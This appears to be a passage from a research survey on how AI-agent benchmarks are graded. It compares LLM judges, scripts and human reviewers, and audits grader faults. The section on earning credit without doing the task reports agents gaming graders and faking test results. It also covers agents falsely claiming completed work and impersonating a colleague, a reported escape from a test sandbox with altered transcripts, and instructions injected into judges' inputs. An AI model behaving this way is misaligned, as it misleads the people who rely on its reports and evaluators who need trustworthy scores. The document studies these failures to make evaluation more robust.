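Replacing GPT-4o mini with o4-mini made the largest difference, followed by adding explicit criteria. Shuffling the rubric and averaging five scores helped less and takes five times as many calls to the judge. Wang and colleagues chose o4-mini because Claude Sonnet 4 was only slightly better and cost more than three times as much per word of output.

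All of these ratings come from 50 tasks written for the comparison, which use only a web search server and a server for times and dates. The benchmark's own tasks use 28 servers, and agents often make dozens of calls per task, so the judge has much more to read. Mo and colleagues found that their judge made mistakes on long traces, so this benchmark's judge may agree with people less on the actual benchmark tasks.

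### A program can disagree with people just as much

Human verdicts can also be used to test a grader that isn't a language model, such as DynamicMCPBench's program. Kamiński and colleagues had people review all 750 results of one agent, Qwen3.6-35B, for a total of 975 reviews. The program agreed with the reviewer in 73.7% of the reviews, with a kappa of about 0.46.

This is close to the kappa for LiveMCPBench's judge over both of its agents, but the two graders make opposite errors:

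| | LiveMCPBench's judge | DynamicMCPBench's program |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human verdicts compared | 190 | 975 |
| Agreement | 78.9% | 73.7% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Runs failed by people that the grader passed | 43% | 10% |
| Runs passed by people that the grader failed | 11% | 32% |

The tasks and agents differ, so these figures don't establish which grader is better. They do show that kappa alone is not enough to choose one, because it treats wrongly passing a run the same as wrongly failing one. People agree with 95% of the passes given by DynamicMCPBench's program and 82% of those given by LiveMCPBench's judge. But the program also rejects about a third of the runs that people consider successful, so Kamiński and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds on what agents can do.

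The paper's abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable. That number measures how much the reviewers agreed with each other about whether the program was right. It can be high even when they agree that the program made mistakes, so it doesn't show how much they agreed with the program.

### What makes agreement high

A judge can also disagree with people much more than any of these did. In PROBE, a study from October 2026 that does not use MCP, a judge flagged violations in 77% of cases, while people found them in 20%. Even if the judge caught every violation that people found, the two disagreed on 57% of cases, and kappa was only about 0.14. High agreement on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will agree with people on a different question.

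The choice of judge model clearly matters. When two of the studies changed the judge and kept the tasks the same, agreement on LiveMCPBench ranged from 59% to 81%, and the average rating on MCP-Bench rose from 0.95 to 1.48. But the best agents are not always the best judges. Claude Opus 4 was the second-best agent on LiveMCPBench but agreed with people only 60–70% of the time as a judge, while GPT-4.1 mini, a much weaker agent, reached about 75%. The judges in all four MCP studies date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better, particularly with long traces, but someone would still have to check them against people on the benchmark being used.

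The evidence that reference answers improve agreement is less direct. MCP-AgentBench and LiveMCP-101, which give the judge a reference, report higher kappas than LiveMCPBench, which gives it only key points. However, the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, agents and raters, and LiveMCP-101 uses the more lenient kind of kappa. None of these studies tests the effect properly by having the same judge grade the same runs with and without the reference. MCP-Bench comes closest with a comparison of prompts, in which explicit criteria raised the average rating from 1.09 to 1.43.

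Narrower questions probably help for a similar reason, since they leave less for the judge and the human rater to interpret differently. In LiveMCP-101, the same judge agreed more closely with experts about results than about traces. In LiveMCPBench, 19 of the 40 disagreements were about how complete a result had to be or how much its details mattered. Asking whether a file contained five particular titles would have left less room for either kind of disagreement.

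## How often do scripts and judges give wrong verdicts?

Comparing a grader's verdicts with people's shows how often they disagree, but not always which is wrong. Giving the grader answers already known to be right or wrong tests it more directly.

### Answers of known correctness

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the script-writing system Veritas, tested the official graders of six benchmarks in this way. The table shows the main kinds of test answer, using the task of cancelling a hotel booking for 12 June when the guest has another for 21 June:

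| Test answer | How to make it | In the booking task | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Use the benchmark's own solution | Cancel the 12 June booking | Pass |
| Empty run | Do nothing | Leave both bookings in place | Fail |
| Near-miss | Remove one step or slightly change one value | Cancel the 21 June booking | Fail |
| Harmless variant | Add something that makes no difference | Look up the booking twice, then cancel it | Pass |

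Test answers can also be faulty. For example, removing a step doesn't make a run wrong if the step was unnecessary. So when a verdict differed from the expected one, Zhang and colleagues decided by hand whether the grader or the test answer was at fault. They excluded tasks whose reference solution failed in their own copy of the environment, because their setup might have caused the failure.

On two benchmarks, they also deleted individual checks from the official grader to see whether the verdict on any test answer would change. If no verdict changed, the test answers could not have shown that the check was missing.

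The results show which faults a grader has, but not how many verdicts on a leaderboard are wrong. A script may accept half of all near-misses, but this causes few wrong verdicts if real agents rarely make those mistakes.

### MCP-Atlas's judge on 500 tasks

The only one of the six benchmarks that uses MCP is MCP-Atlas, where a judge compares the agent's answer with a list of claims. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on 500 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks:

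| What the judge received | What should happen | Tasks where it didn't |
|---|---|---:|
| The reference claims, word for word | Every claim is fulfilled | 25 |
| The same input twice | The verdict stays the same | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | The judge accepts it | 47 |
| Numbers that are 4% off | The judge accepts them | 100 |
| Numbers that are 6% off | The judge rejects them | 40 |

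The judge's verdict changed on 14% of tasks even though the researchers set its temperature to zero. At this setting, a model always picks the most likely next word, so the same input should nearly always produce the same output.

Zhang and colleagues don't name the model they used as the judge. Bandi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as MCP-Atlas's main judge and repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The audit may have used a different model, so its error rates may not apply to the published scores.

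It's also unclear whether a "verdict" in the audit is the mark for one claim or the pass or fail for a whole task. If 72 tasks switched between pass and fail, about one published result in seven could depend on chance. If a task counts as changed whenever any of its claims gets a different mark, the judge is much more consistent, because with an average of 4.7 claims per task, random changes to about 3% of the marks would affect 14% of tasks. Many of these changes would not alter whether the run passes. For example, if one claim in a list of five drops from fulfilled to partially fulfilled, the score falls from 1 to 0.9 and the run still passes.

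The repeated input was probably not the word-for-word claims. The judge gave those full marks on all but 25 tasks. If it also gave less than full marks on about 25 tasks when marking them a second time, the two runs could differ on at most about 50. The researchers may have repeated answers that were harder to mark, in which case the judge would be more consistent on easy ones.

The results for numbers are the least certain. Besides its 5% tolerance, the judge's prompt has other rules that could justify some of the apparent errors. Lowering the year 2024 by 4% gives 1943, which the judge would be right to reject. Raising an engagement rate of 15% by 6% gives 15.9%, which is within the prompt's separate allowance of one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they handled dates and percentages, or how many of the tasks contained a number to change.

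The paraphrase test is the most relevant to ordinary scores, because agents rarely use the exact words of the claims. If each of the 47 rejections counted as a failed task, an agent that answered every question perfectly in its own words would score about 91%. Judge errors may therefore explain some of the gap between the best model's 82.2% and a perfect score.

Scale AI, which created MCP-Atlas, advises people who write claim lists to test them on correct, incorrect and partly correct responses. This should catch badly worded claims. It would also test the judge if the correct responses included a paraphrase and each response was scored twice.

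### State checks accept small mistakes

In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that doesn't use MCP, the official grader can compare the final database with the one the reference solution produces. For some tasks, it also checks for particular tool calls or for certain information in the agent's messages.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 146 airline and banking tasks:

- On 89 tasks, it gave every test answer the correct verdict.
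- On 33 tasks, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. It caught an average of 53% of the near-misses on these tasks.
- On 24 tasks, the empty run passed the database comparison.

In the 24 tasks, the reference solution doesn't change the database either. For instance, a customer may ask for something that the airline's policy forbids, so the agent should refuse. One of these tasks also requires certain information in the agent's messages. The other 23 are graded only on the final state of the database, so an empty run gets full marks. As with lookups, that state is the same whether the agent correctly refuses or does nothing.

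The grader never rejected a harmless variant, but this is weak evidence that it accepts all good runs. The paper's example of a harmless variant is an extra read-only call, which leaves the database unchanged, so a grader that compares databases would be very unlikely to reject it. A harder test would be a run that reaches a different but equally good result, such as booking another flight at the same price.

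The audit also found faults in scripts from four other benchmarks, none of which uses MCP:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Fault |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Gives full marks when one block of the reference code change is missing |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 6 | Accepts a faulty result |
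| TB-Science | 39 | 3 | Accepts a faulty result |

One script from Agents' Last Exam grades a data-processing task in which the agent assigns transactions to customers. The script compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction was assigned to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

Another script is too strict and gives a score of 0 to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters. For Agents' Last Exam, the researchers identified 158 suspected faults that held up under a first review. Of these, 91 made a script too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

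Zhang and colleagues conclude that official graders are more often too lenient than too strict. This is probably true of the graders they tested, but their method makes leniency easier to find. On DeepSWE, for example, they removed parts of correct solutions, which can only show that a script accepts too much. Showing that a script rejects good work requires a correct solution that the script's author didn't expect, and such solutions are difficult to generate automatically. Agents sometimes produce them, so another way to find overly strict scripts is to review the runs that a benchmark marked as failed.

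### How many failed runs were correct?

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents used websites and desktop programs instead of MCP servers.

The reviewers found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 22%. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken, so the failure was not evidence of the agent's ability. For another five runs, the evidence was too unclear to judge the verdict.

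| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed runs reviewed | False rejections | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | Final state of a computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a workplace system | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer, against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

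In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a set of forum posts, but the grader marked the answer wrong. One broken OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked.

WorkArena's checks of individual records are probably the most like MCPMark's checks of Notion and PostgreSQL. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts there, but with only 24 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. OSWorld also checks the final state, and its scripts rejected eight runs in which the agent had found another valid solution. State checks can therefore still reject correct runs if the script allows for only one acceptable result.

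Two language models first labelled all 150 runs using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the two models and two groups, so the overall figure of 15.3% depends partly on who does the reviewing. It also depends on the evidence available, since the two models found 14 and 10 false rejections with screenshots but 8 and 6 without them.

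The 16 false rejections are 10.7% of the failed runs, which is not the same as the share of good runs that the graders rejected. The second figure depends on how many runs passed. Suppose that 10.7% of an agent's failures are false rejections and that all of its passes are correct:

| Published score | True success rate | Share of good runs rejected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 49% |

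A weak agent's failures are probably genuine more often than a strong agent's, so the second row is likely too pessimistic. The study sampled no passed runs, so it can't show whether false acceptances cancel out some of these errors.

### A script and a judge on the same runs

None of these studies gives a script and a judge the same runs. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, did this for desktop tasks in which agents use ordinary programs through screenshots, clicks and typing. People, a script and an LLM judge each graded 120 completed runs, and the script and the judge used the same checklists:

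| Agreement with people | Script | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole runs | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Individual checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole runs because a run passes only if it meets every item on its checklist. The benchmark's tasks average about seven items each, so a judge that is usually right about each item has several chances to get the verdict wrong.

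The judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions, selects the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looks at the screenshots from those steps. It can request more screenshots. The script reads the program's data directly. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot may look almost right, but the script will find one cell wrong and the other empty. Screenshots also miss terminal output that has scrolled out of view.

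Direct access to the data explains only part of the scripts' lead over the judge, because Wei and colleagues had already repaired many of the scripts. Before the repairs, the scripts agreed with people on 85.2% of the same runs, or about 102 of 120, only seven more than the judge. The repairs added the other 11 runs to the lead.

To find faulty scripts, the researchers had an agent attempt 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the scripts' results with the verdicts of an LLM evaluator. The two disagreed on at least one item in 159 runs, and the script was wrong in 76 of these. An automatic procedure corrected 68 of the 76, usually on its first attempt. This method would have missed any mistake that the script and the evaluator both made.

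A model that is less accurate than a script can still help test it. A benchmark builder could run both on a trial set and have a person examine only the disagreements. In this case, the script was wrong in about half of the disagreements.

The comparison somewhat favours scripts, since the researchers excluded 17 tasks that scripts couldn't fully check. The judge's disadvantage might also be smaller with MCP. If an agent reads a spreadsheet through an MCP server, the trace can contain each cell's exact contents, so the judge doesn't have to interpret an image. But if the agent doesn't reread the spreadsheet after changing it, the judge still has to rely on the server's response to the change.

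No published study appears to compare the verdicts of a verification script and an LLM judge with human verdicts on the same MCP runs. DynamicMCPBench comes closest, but its judge models reconsidered only the requirements that the program had marked as failed. MCPMark's runs would suit a full comparison because each has both a script's verdict and a trace that a judge could read.

### Checking the scripts before anyone uses them

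Some faults can be found without running an agent. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, verification script and environment settings, and prompts it to find contradictions among them.

BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, and its creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instruction requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the script searches the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction will fail. In another, the instruction names a different data file than the reference solution does. Several rounds of human review had missed both faults.

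Tu and colleagues also tried BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already re-examined. The experts' revisions corrected 24 problems, and five models together identified 20 of them (83.3%). The whole audit cost less than $15. The models also reported other problems, and the comparison doesn't show how many of those were false alarms.

The audit by Zhang and colleagues suggests that there could be many wrong verdicts. Their model-based auditor reported 723 suspected faults in the 82 scripts from Agents' Last Exam. A second model tried to refute each report and rejected all but 158. In most of the rejected reports, the auditor had exaggerated a problem or mistaken an intended feature for a fault. It had misread the code or invented numbers in only 4% of them.

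The researchers then turned 70 of the suspected faults into test solutions and ran them, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Almost all the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. A model's report is therefore a good reason to test a script, but not enough reason to change it.

### Corrections to MCP benchmarks

At least one MCPMark task has the kind of contradiction that BenchGuard looks for. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) reuses some of the benchmark's database tasks, including one about a company's employees. That task's detailed instructions tell the agent to add two employees and delete one, which leaves nine. The published verification query also implies nine, but the instruction's final sentence says there should be ten. An agent that adds another employee to comply with that sentence would probably fail.

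A corrected edition of MCPMark seems to exist. Moonshot AI's June 2026 model card, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, includes MCPMark-Verified, which the company describes as a human-verified edition of the benchmark.

Kimi K2.6 scored almost 17 points higher on MCPMark-Verified than on the original MCPMark. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists a score of 55.9 on the original. Codersera's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026), a guide that reproduces Moonshot AI's later results, lists 72.8 for the same model on MCPMark-Verified.

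Faulty scripts probably explain only part of the difference. For them to explain all of it, with the tasks and runs otherwise the same, 38% of the model's original failures would have to be false rejections, more than twice the share of wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found. The new edition may also have clearer instructions or fewer tasks, and Moonshot AI may have tested the model with different settings. There seems to be no public list of the corrected scripts, and no comparable edition or audit of MCP-Universe.

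The scripts that remain after human verification can also be wrong. Experts screened the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests, but according to Zhang and colleagues, a later study found that 26 of the tasks still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

The best way to measure the effect of MCPMark's corrections would be to save the final states from one set of runs and grade them with both the old and new scripts. Any difference in the score would then come from the scripts alone, and people could check the runs whose verdicts changed.

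## How can an agent earn credit without doing the task?

Every false acceptance gives an agent credit it hasn't earned. Sometimes the agent makes an ordinary mistake and the grader misses it. In other cases, the agent gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Both depend on what the grader reads. Most demonstrated cases come from benchmarks that don't use MCP, but some MCP benchmarks share their design choices.

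### Missing work and unwanted changes

An agent can skip a requirement that the script doesn't check without losing credit. In their audit of official graders, Zhang and colleagues found that the script for a survival-analysis task searched the agent's code for certain patterns but never ran it. The script passed a solution that used random numbers as survival times. Another script checked a list of genes but didn't penalise wrong entries, so an agent could have listed every gene without losing credit.

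*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports similar problems in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. An agent could pass some tasks by listing every possible answer, and others by doing nothing. Benchmark builders can find both faults before release by testing each script on an empty run and on an answer that lists everything.

Scripts can also miss damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. The run failed and earned no credit. But if the agent had found the repository some other way and finished the task, a script that checked only the finished work would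 have passed it, even though the account was still renamed.

A list of forbidden effects, like the ones in DynamicMCPBench, catches only the damage its author foresees, and few authors would think to forbid renaming a chat account. Comparing the whole final state with the expected one, as τ²-bench does with its databases, catches any unexpected change. This works well for a small simulated database, but in a real GitHub or Notion account, many harmless details differ between runs. For those accounts, it is more practical to choose the parts that the task shouldn't affect and check that they are unchanged.

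An agent can take improper steps and still reach a perfect final state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study in which 27–78% of runs that passed τ-bench broke procedural rules, for example by skipping a required policy check. These figures are uncertain because the study relied partly on LLM judges to find the violations.

### Answers an agent can look up

An agent with access to the web or a repository may look up the answer to a task instead of working it out. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. The model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the repository's history.

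*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on the open web by testing Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-search agent, on questions from six medical benchmarks. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one benchmark, MedMCQA, the agent retrieved a page containing both the question and the answer.

The effect on the score was much smaller. When the agent retrieved the answer, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% when its searches had only returned links to sites that host benchmark data or exam questions. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaked answers would have raised the MedMCQA score by about 3 points. The researchers estimate that scores across the benchmarks were inflated by up to 4%. The increase could be larger on tasks that agents usually fail, because a leaked answer would more often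 turn a failure into a success.

A similar exploit may be possible in MCP-Universe. Luo and colleagues have published its code, and some of its tasks give agents access to GitHub or Google Search, so an agent could look for the answers that the static evaluators use. The dynamic evaluators are safer because they fetch the answer when they grade, but an agent could still read their code to learn what they check. It would be worth searching the traces to see whether any agent has done this.

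Disconnecting agents from the internet would stop them from looking up the benchmark's answers but make many MCP tasks impossible. Blocking only the benchmark's own pages is easier, but copies may appear on forums and other sites. A stronger defence is to ask about data that exist only in the benchmark's workspace, such as an invented Notion database, and to keep the answers off the web.

### MCP-Atlas's public and private tasks

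Bandi and colleagues divided MCP-Atlas's 1,000 tasks randomly into two halves. They published one half with its claim lists and reference solutions and kept the other private. Most models score higher on the public half:

| Models | Average lead on public tasks |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI | 8.4 points |
| Google | 5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 4.8 points |
| Open-source | 3.8 points |

For individual models, the gap ranges from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to +9.6 for one of OpenAI's models. Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate, but warn that they are not direct evidence of contamination.

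This caution seems right, because the public half may be easier. If the tasks were split at random, a model that passes 65% of them would have scores on the two halves that differ by no more than about 6 points 95% of the time. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an easier public half would help most of them at once.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's larger gaps, which are at least 7 points for every OpenAI model. But one of those models, o3 Pro, dates from mid-2025 and probably predates the publication of the tasks. If so, it can't have learned the answers in training, though it could still have found them during the evaluation. Its traces would show whether it did.

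Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping tasks private prevents only one of five kinds of leak, in which the tasks themselves enter a model's training data. A model may still have learned the documents used to write a private task, or it may find the answer in the test environment. Keeping tasks private also prevents an agent from finding a copy online, as long as nobody publishes one.

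An agent may look up an answer in one run and not in another, so benchmark designers can't rule this out in advance. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each score with a record of the controls used in that evaluation. They had two people review 41 model reports and evaluation papers, none of which addressed all five kinds of leak.

### Graders that the agent can alter

Even if a script checks every requirement, an agent can pass without doing the task if it can change how the script runs. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. All three benchmarks run their tests in an environment that the agent or its submitted code can modify, and they accept the reported results as correct. The exploit changed the reporting so that failed tests appeared to pass.

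Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in benchmarks. It produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks it examined, none of which uses MCP, and achieved what the researchers call near-perfect scores on nine. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about Zhu and colleagues' checklist, describes a similar fault in the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, where an agent could overwrite the test files.

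BenchJack was built to find exploits, but ordinary agents sometimes find them too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of its evaluation runs without being told to (cited by Wang, Li and colleagues).

Patches to the benchmarks stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Only four benchmarks became much more secure after one round of repairs. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in these four were still exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left. The other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained vulnerable because the agent and the grader shared an environment, and fixing that requires moving the grader out of it.

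MCP makes it fairly easy to keep the verification script separate from the agent. If an agent edits a Notion page through an MCP server, the script can read the page from another computer with its own login. But the agent could interfere with grading if a benchmark gives it a terminal in the container where the script will later run.

Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said the models had reached the answers, but an independent investigation concluded that they were attacking the scoring system. The run transcripts had also been altered, so they were not reliable evidence on their own. This was a single case with relaxed safety settings, but it is a good reason to keep network logs where the agent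 can't reach them.

### Confident reports of unfinished work

A judge is vulnerable in a different way, because much of what it reads is the agent's own account. Advani studied 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on τ²-bench. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had done something it hadn't, such as issue a refund. The figure was 3% on telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer can check the result.

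Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could distinguish these false reports from real successes. Judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false report as more suspicious than a random success, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the full task specification didn't help.

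The judges were also more lenient towards agents that claimed success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave failed runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 points lower when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted the problem. An honest agent could therefore score worse than a dishonest one with the same results. LiveMCPBench's judge was also prone to accepting an agent's mistaken belief that it had finished.

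The obvious defence is to let the state override the agent's account, as Zhang and colleagues do in Veritas. When no evidence can confirm a requirement, their script must list it as unchecked instead of inventing a substitute test. Removing the part of Veritas that contains both rules lowered its kappa on τ²-bench from 0.79 to 0.73. This effect is modest, and slightly smaller than the difference between repeated runs of another system.

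If the state isn't available, the trace may still contain the evidence a judge needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence that the agent was wrong appeared before the run failed, but the agent usually ignored it. A judge that has to find a tool result for each of the agent's claims would be more likely to notice this evidence than one that only gives an overall impression.

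### How much an agent's wording matters

Runs with confident endings may differ from other runs in more than their wording. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of wording by rewriting only the agent's stated reasoning in 800 runs on web tasks. The actions and screenshots stay the same, so the correct verdict does too. In one run, the agent selected 31 March as a check-in date instead of 30 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the original run as a failure, but marked it as a success when the rewritten reasoning included a claim that the date was correct.

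Rewrites that only made the agent sound more confident typically raised the rate of false acceptances by 5 to 10 percentage points. Invented claims of progress had a larger effect on most judges, and warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped only partly:

| Judge | Increase in false acceptances | Increase with a warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
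| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |

o4-mini, MCP-Bench's judge, was among the more robust models, but its rate of false acceptances still more than doubled, rising by 7.5 points. The exact numbers probably don't transfer to MCP, where the judge reads tool results as text instead of interpreting screenshots.

Judging against a list of key points, as LiveMCPEval does, also reduced the effect, but less consistently. Some of these measures also made judges reject more good runs. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, AUROC changed only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge still has to work out from the tool results whether the agent did the task.

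Length can also mislead a judge. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Advani's judges saw only the agent's calls and tended to treat longer sequences as evidence of success, even when no call changed anything. Bandi and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, are concerned about style bias, but neither group measures it on MCP tasks. A claim list should reduce this bias because extra text earns no credit unless it contains a required fact.

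### Text addressed to the judge

An agent's answer could also contain instructions to the judge, such as a request for full marks. If the judge's prompt doesn't clearly separate the answer from the grading instructions, the judge may follow the agent's instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues list this as one of eight types of benchmark flaw and cite earlier demonstrations on judges of ordinary text. None of their main exploits used this method, but only one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena, uses an LLM judge.

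With MCP, instructions aimed at the judge could reach it even if the agent never wrote them. A web page or GitHub issue can contain such instructions, and a tool that reads it will copy them into the trace. LiveMCPEval's judge reads the trace, while MCP-AgentBench's judge is less exposed because it sees only the final answer. This is a possible weakness of these benchmarks, not a documented exploit.

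Benchmark builders can mark all text from the run as material to grade. They can also test the judge on failed runs that contain harmless examples of instructions telling it to give credit. If the verdict changes, the judge isn't safe to use.

### Correct answers without any tools

When a grader checks only the final answer, an agent can pass by remembering or guessing it. With web search turned off, Tongyi DeepResearch still answered 89.0% of the questions in the medical benchmark MedQA correctly, compared with 91.3% with search. The score with search is therefore weak evidence of how well it searches.

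An agent could in principle earn credit on MCP-Atlas without doing the task, because the verdict depends only on the answer. Bandi and colleagues found that o3 Pro called no tools in 40.1% of its failed runs, or about 22% of all its runs. It therefore often failed when it skipped the tools, but these figures don't include runs that passed without them. Many answers would also be nearly impossible to guess, such as the campaign dates stored in a Notion database.

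When designing MCP-Universe, Luo and colleagues replaced tasks that models could easily complete without the servers. Other benchmarks could find and replace such tasks by running every task with the tools turned off, and they could publish the score. They could also require a relevant tool call before accepting an answer. Counting calls is not enough, since MCP-Bench gives credit for valid calls that contribute nothing to the task.

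### Training against a grader

These weaknesses matter more when developers use a grader to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader's mistakes therefore affect what the agent learns.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task it can sometimes do and 100 at one that is too hard for it. The judge passes every real success and half of the false reports, about the rate at which LiveMCPBench's judge passed bad runs:

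| What the agent does | Feasible task: attempts | Rewarded | Impossible task: attempts | Rewarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completes the task | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsely reports success | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Admits failure | 80 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

A third of the rewarded attempts on the feasible task are false reports, as are all of those on the impossible task. An agent never earns credit for admitting failure, so training will make it less honest, and the hardest tasks will have the strongest effect.

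Grading errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour do less harm. If the judge passed 5% of failed attempts at random, false reports would earn no more than honest ones, so training would not favour them. But if a script rejects every run that doesn't use one particular tool, the agent will learn to use that tool even when another is better.

Training can also make a grader's measured error rate out of date. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 attempts hardly affects a benchmark score, but training can make it common if it earns a reward every time. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that uses a flawed script to improve itself will optimise for the flaw, although they have not yet tested their own scripts in such a system. Wang, Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that had learned to game one evaluation used the same strategies in other settings.

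Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding changes in state instead of the agent's reports of them, and by giving some credit for correctly saying a task is impossible. They also need a second grader that isn't used in training, or people who regularly check a sample of rewarded runs. If the training score keeps rising while the independent score doesn't, the agent is probably learning to exploit the grader's mistakes.

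## Which tasks can only a judge grade?

Scripts avoid some of these weaknesses, since confident wording doesn't affect a database check. But nobody can write a script to judge whether a holiday plan is sensible or a scientific explanation is sound. Tasks that need such judgments usually also have requirements that a script could check, so the limits of scripts are easiest to see by looking at each requirement separately.

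### A week of hiking from Denver

Wang and colleagues print one MCP-Bench task in which a user wants a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver. The agent has servers for maps, weather and national parks. The request contains at least a dozen requirements:

| What the user wants | Can a script check it? |
|---|---|
| A seven-day plan that starts and ends in Denver | Yes |
| Parks in Colorado, Utah or Wyoming with campgrounds | Yes |
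| The "best" parks, with "solid" trails | Only after someone defines both words |
| The three closest of these by driving time | Yes, once someone has fixed the list of candidates |
| Distance, driving time and directions for each leg | Yes, with a tolerance |
| A rough elevation change for each leg | Only after someone defines it |
| Active park alerts | Yes, if the script reads them at about the same time as the agent |
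| Days with more than a 50% chance of rain | Yes, with the same condition |
| Visitor centre hours, and the weather each morning and night | Yes |
| Where to get a campsite or attend an event | Partly, because free campsites may require booking data |
| Hotels within about 20 km of a nearby town or landmark | Yes |
| A day-by-day agenda that makes sense | No |

The request for the elevation change is ambiguous, because a road over a mountain pass can climb 1,000 metres and end at the altitude where it began. The answer could then be either zero or 1,000 metres, so a script has to pick one or accept both.

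A plan could pass every check in the table and still be bad. It might put the hardest hike straight after a six-hour drive, or go back through Denver between two parks. The task author could add a rule against each of these, but a limit on driving before a hike would also reject a plan whose long drive leads to the only dry park that day. Agents will also make mistakes that the author didn't anticipate.

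### Why a melanoma resists treatment

In another task from Wang and colleagues, a user asks why melanomas with the BRAF V600E mutation so often become resistant to treatment. The mutation keeps a growth signal active, and the drugs vemurafenib and dabrafenib block the altered protein.

| What the user wants | Can a script check it? |
|---|---|
| The mutation's frequency in the general population | Yes |
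| Its classification in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants | Yes |
| Phase 2 or 3 trials that are recruiting patients with the mutation | Yes, from a trial registry |
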